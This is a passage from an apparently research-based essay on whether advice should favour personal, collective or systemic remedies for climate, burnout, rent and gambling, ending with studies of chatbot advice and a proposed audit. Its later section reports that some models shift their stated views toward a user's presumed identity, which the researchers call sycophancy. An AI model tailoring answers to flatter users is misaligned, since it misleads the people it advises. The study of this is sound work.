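Most of these experiments recorded opinions or promises, and the results differ when researchers measure behaviour. Maki and colleagues combined 77 results in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (2019). Taking up one green behaviour raised people's intention to take up another by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect was −0.03 on their actual behaviour and −0.01 on their support for policy.

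Geiger and colleagues updated this work with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. Their estimate of spillover to intentions was 0.15, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.31. For behaviour it was 0.01, with a range from −0.13 to 0.16, and the data strongly favoured no spillover. So there is little reason to expect that starting to recycle will make a user more or less likely to take further action, such as activism.

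These averages don't contradict the carbon tax experiments, because nobody in those experiments took up a new behaviour. The averages could also include positive and negative effects that cancel out. Geiger and colleagues found that positive spillover was most likely when people felt they had a choice, were told why the behaviour was worthwhile, and faced no financial reward or penalty. Raimi reported that appeals to protect the environment can increase policy support, while appeals to save money can reduce it or leave it unchanged. An assistant that recommends insulation purely as a way to cut bills may therefore build less support for climate policy than one that also mentions emissions, though a user who asked about bills may not want to hear about the climate.

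Köbrich León and colleagues tested whether doing a task to help the climate affects people's willingness to sign a petition for climate policy. The task was to sort 30 photographs of food by meat content, to help build an app that estimates the climate impact of meals. The 10,670 German respondents could then sign a real petition for a car tax that depends more on carbon dioxide emissions. Because people who volunteer differ from those who don't to begin with, the researchers isolated the task's effect by making it a little easier to accept for some respondents, chosen at random. Doing the task had no detectable effect on signing. Making the task harder didn't change this, and neither did replacing the petition with one about loneliness.

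Picard and Banerjee (2026), in *Unpacking the side effects of social norm nudges*, used the same approach with 2,775 English meat-eaters. Some read a message about other people's behaviour that was meant to encourage vegetarian choices. All participants chose a meal from menus that varied in how prominently they showed vegetarian dishes, and could then donate to environmental charities. Choosing a vegetarian dish slightly increased donations. But among people whom a statistical model classed as trying to follow the norm, the message reduced donations by more than choosing a vegetarian dish increased them.

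Picard and Banerjee suspected that the message made these people feel pressured, so that they complied and then lost interest in doing more. The meals were hypothetical and the subgroup analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If the result holds, the message used to promote a tip can do harm even when the tip itself does not. An assistant recommending lentils would then do better to explain what beef does to the climate than to say "Most people like you are cutting down on meat."

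### Stating magnitudes usefully

Goldwert and colleagues told people accurately how personal actions compare, and commitment to collective action still fell. In the carbon tax experiment, support for the tax recovered after researchers told people how little a nudge achieves. The results may differ because the first study compared personal actions with each other, while the second compared the nudge with total emissions. A ranking of personal actions shows that skipping a flight cuts emissions more than recycling does, but it doesn't show how much of the problem would remain if everybody did both.

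Raimi's advice, which follows the second model, is to use a graphic showing that insulating an attic saves more energy than turning off lights, and that a carbon tax would do more than either. An assistant could similarly say that skipping one long return flight cuts emissions by about 1.7 tonnes, roughly an eighth of an average North American's yearly emissions from consumption, and add that no household can clean up the power grid without a change in policy. Nobody has established whether numbers work better here than plain statements such as "this helps, but only a little".

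Raimi also recommended choosing personal measures that have a large effect, so that the advice does some good even if it reduces political support. The gain can outweigh the loss. On the Canadian figures, the average vote carries a share of 6.7 tonnes of savings. If tips about flying made one reader in a hundred stay at home on election day, the loss would average 0.067 tonnes per reader. Four more readers in a hundred skipping a long flight would make up for that. These figures are only shares of responsibility, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why crowding out of a percentage point or two is a poor reason to withhold good advice about flights, though a better one for leaving out tips that save almost nothing.

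### What moves people to act together

Avoiding crowding out would at best keep collective action at its existing level. Madalina Vlasceanu, a senior member of the team that tested the rankings, said in the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* that "you can't get structural change without individuals demanding it". Her group then looked for ways to increase that demand.

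*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 short online messages and exercises in one experiment with 31,324 Americans. Nearly all of the 17 were chosen from experts' proposals. The control group watched a video about tying knots. All participants could then take part in three kinds of advocacy: raising public awareness, influencing politics, and moving or donating money.

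The most consistently effective message combined examples of successful climate campaigns with the claim that taking part would make people happier and better connected. It raised scores for public awareness by 10 percentage points and for political advocacy by 6. An appeal to keep America's natural places pure and sacred raised financial advocacy the most, by 6 points. It also worked on that measure among Republicans, on whom most of the messages had little effect. Appeals to collective guilt over past emissions, and to side benefits such as jobs and health, did no better than the control material about knots.

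These scores average very different things. The public awareness score combines newsletter sign-ups, willingness to share a video, and promises to attend a march and to start a conversation, so a gain of 10 points doesn't mean that 10 more people in 100 did something. The promises may also overstate what people would do. In the control group, 65 percent committed to attending climate marches, but only 22 percent signed up for a newsletter and 19 percent reported signing a petition.

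Two outcomes required effort or money: writing a letter that the researchers delivered to the participant's representative, and donating to an environmental organisation. The appeal to purity increased donations the most, raising the average gift by 7 percent of the maximum. A message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic increased letter writing the most, although it was not among the leaders on the combined scores. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27 percent, which would take the share of writers from 41 percent to about 47. The message that gets the most people to promise action may therefore not be the one that gets the most people to write letters.

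The megastudy is also relevant to crowding out because some of its messages combined personal and collective action. One listed eating less meat and buying efficient appliances alongside voting, protesting and putting pressure on businesses. Another corrected people's beliefs about what climate change would cost them and said that everyday choices make a difference but that people achieve more by acting together. This second message produced the largest rise in commitments to fly less and eat less beef, 6 points, and also increased advocacy. A third criticised the carbon footprint as BP's way of shifting blame and told people to organise. Goldwert and colleagues counted all three among the consistently strong performers. Mentioning personal measures evidently needn't reduce collective action, provided that the message also gives collective action substantial attention.

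Participants also did less as they went down the list of actions, which the researchers had put in random order. Survey fatigue probably explains this, but users tire of long answers too. If an assistant doesn't suggest joining a campaign until the seventh bullet point, some users may not act on it.

The researchers invited everyone back two weeks later. Only about a quarter returned, and among them no message had a detectable effect on advocacy. With so few people, the follow-up could have missed a modest lasting effect, but there is no evidence yet that five minutes of encouragement still makes a difference after two weeks.

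Beliefs about effectiveness seem to matter more for collective action than for personal action. In the control group of the rankings experiment, people's commitments to personal actions depended mostly on how easy they thought the actions were, while their commitments to collective actions depended more on whether they thought the actions would work. Similarly, in the megastudy's follow-up analyses, a stronger belief that people can bring about change together accounted for most of the leading message's success, though its emotional part also contributed. In a different tournament of 17 interventions, the most effective way to motivate action was to have people picture the future effects of climate change on themselves and those close to them, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025).

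Planning may help as well. In *Action planning interventions to promote individual and collective climate action*, Lydic, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) had 1,586 people plan personal actions such as driving less, plan collective ones such as contacting an elected official, or do neither. Those who planned were asked to imagine the action in detail, think about possible obstacles, and decide in advance how to respond to them. Both kinds of planning increased people's intentions to do what they had planned.

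The effect spread to actions that people had not planned, but only within the same type. Planning to drive less made people more willing to take other personal measures, but not to contact an official. Planning collective action also did more than planning personal action to convince people that their actions, including personal ones, had an impact. These findings are about intentions, which the meta-analyses suggest are easier to shift than behaviour. Still, a user who wants to do something political probably needs help with the political step, such as whom to write to, what to ask for and which evening the group meets.

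## Personal troubles with shared causes: work, housing and health

A nurse with burnout or a tenant facing a rent increase is asking about harm to themselves, whereas the harm from a user's emissions falls mostly on other people. In *The Sociological Imagination*, Mills (1959) distinguished private troubles, which lie within a person's character and immediate surroundings, from public issues, which arise from the way a society's institutions fit together. Sociologists still use this distinction for such cases. Mills thought that if one person in a city of 100,000 is unemployed, it makes sense to look at that person's skills and opportunities. But if 15 million people are unemployed in a nation with 50 million employees, "the very structure of opportunities has collapsed", and nobody can solve the problem using only the opportunities open to one person.

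Even when unemployment has shared causes, advice on job applications might get one person a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, somebody else misses out and unemployment stays the same, but the user's trouble is over. Mills recognised that people can escape a trouble without solving the issue. A rich family can deal with the problems of a big city by keeping a flat in the centre, a house on a hundred acres forty miles away, and a helicopter. This is an individual solution in the sense used in the Leiden experiments, and most city-dwellers can't afford it.

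Mills also complained that people often described public issues in terms of "the psychiatric", and researchers have since looked for this habit in assistants' advice. But whatever the cause of her burnout, the nurse needs relief before next year's hospital budget. Acting with others could also take up her free time and put her at risk at work, because she would be putting pressure on her own employer.

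### Programmes that help workers cope

Many employers respond to stress by offering resilience training, mindfulness classes or wellbeing apps. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) compared participants in such programmes with non-participants, using a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations. Participants appeared no better off on a range of wellbeing measures.

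The survey recorded each person's wellbeing only once, so it can't rule out a benefit. Suppose people who sign up for a course start at 55 on a 100-point scale, everyone else is at 60, and the course adds 5 points. The survey would find no difference even though the course worked. Fleming examined this kind of selection bias, but only an experiment can reliably remove it.

The University of Illinois ran such an experiment with 4,834 employees. It randomly chose 3,300 for a two-year programme of health screening, questionnaires and classes on topics like exercise, nutrition and stress, with cash rewards and paid time off. *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) found no significant effect on 16 physical measurements, on diagnoses or on the use of medical care. The programme did make people more likely to have a regular doctor (92 percent,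 compared with 86 percent in the control group).

Only 903 of the 3,300 took part in a class in the first autumn, and 342 in the final term, so the trial is better evidence on the effects of offering a programme than of completing one. It also mostly measured physical health, which is weak evidence of whether a stress class helps with burnout. But it showed how such programmes can benefit an employer without making anyone healthier. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018) suggested in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* that they may attract and keep employees whose medical costs are already low. *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* describes a similar trial at a large American warehouse retailer. After 18 months, employees reported some healthier habits, but the trial found no differences in clinical measures, health spending or employment outcomes.

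Help aimed at stress looks more promising. *Individual‐level interventions for reducing occupational stress in healthcare workers* (Tamminga, Emal and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 117 randomized trials with 11,119 participants. Relaxation, exercise and other ways of taking one's mind off stress lowered emotional exhaustion by the equivalent of 6.8 points on a 54-point scale. That would take the average healthcare worker in the review's reference group from 23.6 to 16.8, which is in the low range (below 18).

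Tamminga and colleagues rated this evidence as low certainty. Participants knew whether they were getting help when they rated their own stress. There were also signs of publication bias, which had greatly exaggerated the effects of nudges in earlier research. The benefit may last up to a year, but almost nothing is known about later effects. Still, these trials are a better guide to what might help the nurse than a trial that measured cholesterol.

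### Changing the work itself

*Organizational interventions and occupational burnout* (Bes, Shoman and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found that changing how work is organised reduced exhaustion by 0.30 standard deviations. Almost all the studies were of healthcare workers. The table compares these results with those for individual help.

| Kind of help | Studies | Reduction in stress or exhaustion (standard deviations) | Quality of evidence |
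|---|---|---|---|
| Working on one's response to stress | 41 | 0.37 | Low |
| Relaxation, exercise and other distractions | 35 | 0.55 | Low |
| Several kinds of individual help | 15 | 0.67 | Low |
| Involving staff in changes at work | 9 | 0.34 | Very low |
| Changing workload | 2 | 0.44 | Very low |
| Changes at work plus individual help | 2 | 0.54 | Very low |

The two studies in the last row also appear in the rows above it. On these figures, individual help does at least as well as changing the work. But the comparison is weak, because the two sets of studies measured different outcomes and most of the organisational studies were not randomised. One of the workload studies, which tested a 50 percent increase in staffing at four clinics, included only 69 physicians.

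Even if organisational changes and individual programmes have equal effects per person, an employer has reason to prefer organisational changes because they can reach staff who would not join a programme. *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (Fleming, 2023) describes a well-known trial of a mindfulness app in which only about 13 percent of workers at the two sites took part. If a programme reduces stress by 0.5 standard deviations among 13 percent of staff, the average reduction across all staff is 0.065. A change in workload that reduces stress by 0.3 standard deviations for everyone has more than four times the effect. But a user who has asked for help is already willing to take part, so low participation by colleagues is no reason for an assistant to withhold a useful exercise.

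Aust, Møller and colleagues (2023), in *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment*, examined 52 reviews covering 957 studies. They found strong evidence that organisational changes can reduce burnout, and that giving workers more influence over their hours improves work-life balance, though its effects on health were less consistent. Giving workers more control over their tasks often improved health, but tended to have negative effects when employers did it to save money. An assistant that just recommends "more autonomy" may therefore be suggesting a change that a manager can use to cut staff.

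Rules can change workloads too. Since 2004, a law sponsored by a nurses' union has limited how many patients California hospitals can assign to each nurse. A 2010 study by Linda Aiken and colleagues found that nurses on medical and surgical wards in California cared for about two fewer patients each than those in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. In all three states, nurses whose workloads met California's limits reported less burnout. Hospitals with lighter workloads may be better run in other ways, so the limits may not explain the whole difference in burnout. But the law is a clear case of collective action producing a systemic remedy for the nurse's problem.

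The British health guidance body NICE recommends both approaches. It advises employers to give all staff access to mindfulness, yoga or meditation, but not to replace organisational measures with individual ones. None of the trials above shows whether offering staff a stress course makes them less likely to ask for better staffing.

### What unions achieve

Evidence that unions reduce burnout is weak. Brajcich, Chung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,701 American surgeons in training for *National Evaluation of the Association Between Resident Labor Union Participation*. Burnout affected 43.0 percent of those in unionised programmes and 43.4 percent of those in non-unionised ones, and breaches of the limits on working hours were about equally common. However, 93 percent of unionised programmes offered four weeks of vacation, compared with 31 percent of non-unionised ones.

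Doctors may form unions because their conditions are bad, which would hide any benefit from unionizing. Brajcich and colleagues tried to correct for this by using regional differences in union coverage among other public employees. Their corrected estimate ranged from an 11-point reduction in burnout to a 42-point increase, so it doesn't establish whether unions help or harm. In Britain, *Did trade unions protect employees' mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Kromydas, Demou and colleagues, 2025) reported that unions gave modest protection against mental distress. But its estimate for the pandemic was a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 1.9-point reduction to a 1.6-point increase.

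Unions' effects on pay seem to depend on the country and period. *Why Do Union Jobs Pay More?* (Beauregard, Lemieux and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Canadian unions raise their workers' pay by around 9 percent. *How Much Do Workers Benefit from Labor Unions?* (Kowarski and Wasser) followed more than two million workers in the United States whose workplaces held union elections between 2002 and 2010. Workers had no long-run gains in earnings or employment where the union won, compared with where it lost. *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure* (Wang and Young, 2022) found that unionisation in earlier decades made American workplaces smaller and more likely to close.

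These American studies concern new unions, which may achieve less than established ones. *Unions and Labor Standards*, from the pro-union Economic Policy Institute, reports that union workers are more likely than non-union workers to have paid sick days, predictable schedules and a say in how many hours they work. Those benefits are closer than a pay rise to what an overworked nurse wants, but the comparison doesn't show that unions caused them. On this evidence, an assistant could reasonably mention a union as a way to bargain over staffing, but shouldn't promise that joining one will relieve burnout.

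### Legal protection and retaliation

US workers don't need a union to act together. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects joint action for "mutual aid or protection". *Concerted Activity*, a page from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, gives examples including discussing pay with colleagues and circulating a petition for better hours. An employer may not fire, discipline or threaten workers for this. Another version of the page, *Concerted activity*, adds that the protection applies even to people with no interest in having a union.

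Joint action can have better legal protection than a personal step that sounds cautious, such as talking to your manager. A nurse who complains to her manager only about her own workload may have no protection under Section 7, but she usually does if she raises a shared complaint on behalf of her colleagues. The employers' association CalChamber describes a 2019 case in which the Board allowed a company to dismiss a man for complaining to a colleague about a customer, because the complaint was "mere griping" with no sign of a group concern. The Board has since taken a broader view, and its interpretation tends to change with its members.

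Legal protection doesn't prevent retaliation. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* includes the case of a practical nurse whose employer fired her to stop her from discussing complaints of favouritism with colleagues. The Board found this illegal. In another case, an employer agreed to reinstate workers with full back pay. Remedies exist, then, but these cases don't show how often employers retaliate. *Unlawful*, a 2019 Economic Policy Institute report by Celine McNicholas and colleagues, counted formal charges and found that employers were accused of illegally firing workers in about a fifth of union elections. That figure can't be used to estimate the risk to a worker like the nurse, because some charges are unfounded, some firings never lead to a charge, and a union election provokes employers more than a request for a better rota.

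A worker who wins may still have spent months without pay, and back pay is normally reduced by whatever the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. The act excludes supervisors, independent contractors, farm workers and government employees, though other laws cover some of them. A nurse at a public hospital, or one who directs other nurses, may therefore have different rights. The act also generally doesn't protect workers who repeatedly refuse compulsory overtime while doing the rest of their jobs. An assistant that suggests that workers refuse shifts together without checking these points could get somebody fired.

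### Three ways to respond to a rent increase

A tenant can sometimes do well by negotiating alone. Suppose the rent is $1,500 a month and the landlord wants 15 percent more, or $1,725. If the tenant leaves and the flat stays empty for a month, the landlord collects $18,975 in the first year. If the tenant offers 6 percent more and stays, the landlord collects $19,080 and avoids the cost of finding somebody new. But if the landlord could fill the flat immediately, it would bring in $20,700, and the landlord would have much less reason to accept the tenant's offer. The tenant's bargaining power therefore depends largely on how quickly landlords can fill similar flats, and an assistant could suggest checking this before drafting a letter.

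The tenant may also have a legal right to pay less. California's Tenant Protection Act of 2019 limits yearly increases on many homes more than 15 years old to 5 percent plus inflation, with a maximum of 10 percent, so a 15 percent increase on one of those homes is illegal. In England, tenants can ask a tribunal to review an increase, but the tribunal compares the new rent with market rents, so a challenge does little for someone whose rent is rising because rents across the area are rising.

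Knowing one's rights isn't always enough to enforce them. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by James Greiner, Cassandra Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy, describes a randomized trait in a Massachusetts court that heard eviction cases. All the tenants got limited help, such as instruction in filling in court forms, and the researchers offered some of them a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about a third of the others. A companion trial in another Massachusetts court found no clear difference. An AI assistant's help resembles the limited kind, so in a serious case it may be most useful for finding the tenant a lawyer quickly.

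There is much less evidence about tenants' associations. No trial like the one on lawyers shows how much they lower rents, and successful campaigns attract more attention than failed ones. In Sweden, tenants' organisations negotiate most rents with landlords, which shows that collective bargaining over rent can work on a national scale. But Swedish law supports this bargaining, and people in Stockholm often wait years for a flat at a negotiated rent. San Francisco has required landlords to meet and confer with tenants' associations since 2022, but in most places landlords can ignore them.

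Tenants who organise also risk retaliation. Some places, such as New York, forbid landlords from punishing tenants for organising, but elsewhere a landlord may be able to refuse to renew a lease without giving a reason.

If tenants win a rent cap, other people may bear some of the cost. In a 2019 paper, Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian studied San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control to small buildings built before 1980. They found that it helped tenants stay in their homes, but that landlords of affected buildings cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 percent, for example by converting flats for sale. They estimated that this raised rents across the city by 5.1 percent, which probably harmed people who were still looking for a flat.

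### Gambling and the message to stop

British bookmakers promoted responsible gambling for years with the slogan "When the fun stops, stop". It makes the gambler solely responsible for stopping, which is hardest for people with a gambling problem. In a randomized online experiment published in 2022, Philip Newall and colleagues found no evidence that the slogan reduced betting.

Gambling also fits what Chater and Loewenstein called the conflictual explanation, in which a problem persists because someone profits from it. A House of Lords committee reported in *Gambling Harm: Time for Action* (2020) that 60 percent of the industry's profits came from the 5 percent of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. If that figure is roughly right, an effective message would cost the industry much of its profit.

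Norway took a far stronger measure in 2007, when it removed slot machines from public places. In a 2009 study, Ingeborg Lund found that people who had used the machines gambled less afterwards and had fewer gambling problems, with no sign that they had moved to other games. Norway later introduced new machines with compulsory loss limits. Lund's finding is good evidence for restricting access to machines, but such a ban is harder to enforce now that people can gamble on a phone.

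None of this helps someone who has just lost a month's wages and wants to win them back tonight, but psychological treatment can. A 2012 Cochrane review by Sean Cowlishaw and colleagues found that cognitive behavioural therapy reduced gambling problems in the first few months after treatment, with little evidence beyond that. British gamblers can also use a free service called GAMSTOP to block themselves from every licensed gambling website for at least six months. This is a much better personal remedy than the slogan, but it works across companies only because the regulator requires all of them to take part.

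### Two opposite errors

An assistant can fail these users by telling someone in distress to organise when they need help today. Union elections and rent campaigns take months, and a person who can barely get through a shift is badly placed to lead one. The shared cause may also explain less of the distress than it seems to. In the survey *Association between mental health and duty hours of postgraduate residents in Japan*, 45.9 percent of doctors who worked over 100 hours a week were depressed, compared with 37.3 percent of all doctors in training. Even if long hours caused the whole difference, most of the depression would remain without them. Someone who may be depressed, or who is thinking about suicide after gambling losses, needs care first, whatever caused the distress.

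The opposite error is to teach a person to cope with something that coworkers could change or the law forbids. Suppose an American worker who earns $20 an hour asks for help with exhaustion and mentions working five unpaid hours a week beyond a 40-hour week. Federal law entitles most hourly workers to one and a half times their usual pay for those hours. At $30 an hour, that comes to $150 a week, or $7,500 over 50 weeks. Breathing exercises might help this worker sleep, but an answer that offered only those would overlook the unpaid overtime, which is the most useful fact in the message. Likewise, helping a California tenant budget for a 15 percent rent increase does the tenant a disservice if the increase is illegal.

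The first error can do harm that is hard to undo, because a worker can't take back a confrontation with an employer. The second is often easier to correct, since a user who learns a relaxation technique this week can still talk to colleagues next week. Assistants therefore have reason to suggest quiet first steps, such as asking colleagues whether they have the same problem, before anything that exposes the user. But coping advice becomes risky when there is a legal deadline. An American worker generally has six months to file a charge with the NLRB and two years to sue for unpaid overtime, and a tenant may have only days to answer an eviction claim.

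## How assistants answer today, and what their answers change

No published study seems to have counted how often assistants offer personal, collective and systemic remedies for the same problem. Researchers have measured related things, such as caution about new policies and the use of therapeutic language, but their findings are not evidence that chatbots treat shared problems as individual ones. There is better evidence on how talking to a chatbot changes people's plans, though nearly all of it concerns the climate or politics rather than work or rent.

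### Caution about new policies

In a 2024 study, Hamish van der Ven and colleagues questioned four chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic about nine environmental problems. The chatbots tended to suggest cautious, incremental solutions, according to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025). But they named governments as most responsible and played down the role of businesses and investors.

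An answer that holds governments responsible uses a systemic frame, even if the remedies it proposes are cautious. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* added that models trained on historical data might emphasise individual actions such as recycling. That may be true, but it's a guess about why the study matters, not one of its results. The study is evidence that older chatbots gave cautious answers.

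Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested 11 models for status quo bias, a preference for existing conditions over change, in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). They wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, and put each to at least six models, for 54,888 prompts in all. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers.

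The policy dilemmas, which account for 28,800 of those prompts, were the most tightly controlled part. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent, and the chatbot says no. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot says to keep it. The team built 24 such scenarios from four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each one with trade-offs of every size from 1 to 100 percent, once as a new plan and once as an existing one.

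The six chatbots in this part approved about 70 percent of existing plans and 34 percent of new ones. A model without status quo bias would approve both equally often. The gap means that in at least 36 of every 100 dilemmas, the chatbots approved the plan when it already existed but not when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2 percent of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

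DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reported that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. This misreads a ratio of odds, since the 70 percent for existing plans is only about twice the 34 percent for new ones. These pooled percentages give odds of 70 to 30 and 34 to 66, a ratio of about 4.5. The higher figure probably comes from comparing the two framings within each scenario and model, which usually gives a larger ratio than pooling. The 28,800 answers are strong evidence about the four topics they cover, but much weaker evidence about policy in general.

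These dilemmas compare one policy with another, so they don't test whether chatbots prefer personal remedies. Status quo bias even favours systemic remedies that already exist. If it extends to housing, an assistant would defend an existing rent cap but hesitate over the same cap in a city without one. A tenant in the second city might hear less about political remedies, but only if the assistant's doubts about a policy also make it less likely to suggest campaigning for it.

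The results on household advice were more mixed. Chatbots were about four times as likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the team called this finding tentative. Recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. This shortfall could come from a preference for the familiar, or just from training on text written when fewer people drove electric cars. Wynes suggested that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

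### Advice to contribute

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) addresses the question more directly, because some of its 22 dilemmas were collective action problems. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* gives two examples: whether to conserve water during a drought and whether to donate to people in greater need. The models gave more altruistic answers than a representative sample of 285 Americans, the equivalent of advising people to contribute in a public goods game.

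But saving water at home is a personal action, even though it contributes to a shared supply. An assistant could give the most altruistic answer to the drought question without suggesting that neighbours press the water company to repair its leaks.

In other dilemmas, achieving a better overall result meant breaking a moral rule. The models were more likely than people to recommend inaction in these cases, such as leaving the law alone when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. A second study with 490 participants found the same pattern. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put. Further experiments in the paper suggested that these biases come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

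A bias towards "no" could matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to join others, though nobody has tested whether it extends to such questions. If it does, a nurse who asks "Should I sign the petition about staffing?" and a colleague who asks "Should I stay out of it?" could both be told no.

### Green attitudes and the user's identity

A cautious model can still express strong environmental concern. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German government survey. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both emotional concern and beliefs about the environment, and four scored below on both. A user who followed the greenest models' advice on heating, electricity, travel and food would cut their emissions by roughly 4 to 5 tonnes a year.

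Every question about behaviour concerned personal conduct, such as buying green electricity, insulating a home or giving up flights, and none concerned joining a campaign. The questions about beliefs covered both sides of the argument. One statement was that each individual is responsible for leaving future generations a liveable environment, and another was that only a fundamental reorganisation of the economy and people's way of life can solve environmental problems. Agreeing with either raised the same score, so a model that agreed only with the first could be rated as green as a model that agreed only with the second. Comparing the answers to those two statements would be a simple first test of whether a model favours individual or collective action.

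The models also had to reply with a single number and no explanation. This format made their answers easy to compare with those of survey respondents, but it can't show what the models would bring up when a user asks for help.

Van der Ven and colleagues found that chatbots were silent about investors, which Kunkel and colleagues suggested may point to a bias towards individual responsibility. But the same chatbots blamed governments most, so a tendency to avoid blaming business seems a better description.

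The most useful part of the study for advice is a small test of whether models shift towards the user's presumed views. Three models answered the questions again after a line such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation" or "I work for an NGO focused on social and environmental justice." On 0-to-10 scales for concern and beliefs, the pair of scores moved an average of 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kunkel and colleagues called this sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear.

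The tendency may have a more innocent explanation. Many of the survey's statements are in the first person, such as one that begins "It worries me", so a model that has just read "I am the CFO" may be predicting how that CFO would answer. The researchers used the same kind of prompt elsewhere to test how accurately models could reproduce the views of known groups. In that test they counted the tendency as a skill, although they counted it as a fault in this one.

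If the shift carries over to advice, the suggestions could go to the wrong people. The charity worker would hear more about changing policy, while the CFO, who could change how a large company buys its energy, would hear less.

### Therapeutic language

Mills complained that people turn public issues into psychiatric ones, and the closest thing to a test of this habit in chatbots uses relationship problems. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four low-cost models' answers to 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum with the highest-voted comment on each post. The models used therapeutic vocabulary, such as talk of healing and self-worth, between 4.7 and 11 times per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2.4 times in the top comments.

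The models also used such language more evenly across emotional and practical problems, while forum users kept it mostly for emotional ones. When somebody asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment recommended dividing it according to income. A model advised the person "to honor your own boundaries around financial security" and to stay open to the partner's perspective.

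That answer makes a question about money sound like one about feelings, but the study compared directive advice with therapeutic advice, not personal action with collective action. On 153 posts where at least 70 percent of the forum's comments favoured leaving, such as posts about abuse or infidelity, the models recommended leaving much less often than the top comments did, and tended to suggest talking to the partner. Leaving is something a person does alone, so this tendency favoured the joint option, which may be the worse one in a case of abuse.

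The models' reluctance to tell people to act might carry over to questions about work and housing. They often recognised the same warning signs as forum users. Yet the top comments contained about five phrases urging or permitting action for every phrase of sympathy or validation, while the models' answers contained roughly one action phrase for every four of sympathy or validation. A nurse who got a similar answer might read that she deserves a manageable workload but not learn whom to ask for one. Reddit voters reward blunt verdicts, so a model can differ from them and still give good advice. More advanced models may also behave differently.

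There seems to be no comparable study of advice on overwork, unions, rent or poverty. These are the topics where the choice between personal and collective remedies most directly affects the person asking.

### An audit that would measure the difference

Researchers could adapt the paired design of the Waterloo study by sending assistants problems about climate, work, housing, debt and health, each in versions that differ in one respect. "My workload is burning me out" might come with or without the sentence "Everyone on my ward says the same." If adding that sentence doesn't make an assistant more likely to mention colleagues, the assistant is ignoring good evidence that the problem is shared. Researchers could also vary the request between "Help me cope", "What can I do?" and "What would fix this?" to measure how much of any lean towards personal remedies comes from the user's wording.

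Coders who didn't know which assistant had written an answer would label each suggestion as personal, collective or systemic, and note whether the user could act on it. "Consider getting involved locally" and "Ask the other eleven households whether they got the same letter" are both collective suggestions, but only the second gives the tenant a specific step to take right away.

The choice of score would make a large difference. For example, a reply to the tenant might give six 40-word tips on finding a cheaper flat, then ten words about perhaps getting involved in housing politics.

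| Way of scoring the reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it mention anything beyond personal action? | Yes |
| Share of suggestions that go beyond personal action | 1 in 7, or 14 percent |
| Share of words | 10 in 250, or 4 percent |
| Steps beyond personal action that the tenant could take now | None |

A fair audit would report all four rows, since a company that wanted to look balanced would report only the first and a critic would report only the last.

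The relationship study counted words from a fixed list, which takes little effort and avoids relying on one AI model to judge another. This worked because a word like "healing" nearly always indicates therapeutic advice. "Union" is a less reliable sign of collective advice, since "ask your union about counselling" recommends a personal remedy. Human coders, or an AI model whose labels people check, would be safer for telling individual from collective advice.

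Testing more problems would improve the estimate more than repeating the same ones. If an assistant always treated a given problem the same way, and mentioned collective action for about half of them, a sample of 60 problems would estimate its overall rate only to within about 13 percentage points, however many times the researchers repeated each one. Asking about 600 problems once each would take as many prompts as asking about 60 problems ten times each, and would narrow the margin to about 4 points.

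The audit would also need messages for which suggesting collective action would be a bad reply, such as one from somebody in acute distress after gambling away a month's wages. Otherwise an assistant could score well by telling everyone to organise. The audit should test the apps people use, including their hidden instructions and memory of earlier conversations, because an assistant that remembers a user's job or politics may answer differently from a model that sees only one message.

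There is no correct percentage to compare the results with, because a tenants' organiser and a debt counsellor would give the same tenant different advice, and both might be right. The paired versions partly avoid this problem, because they show what makes an assistant change its answer, even if people disagree about what the answer should be.

### What a climate chatbot changed

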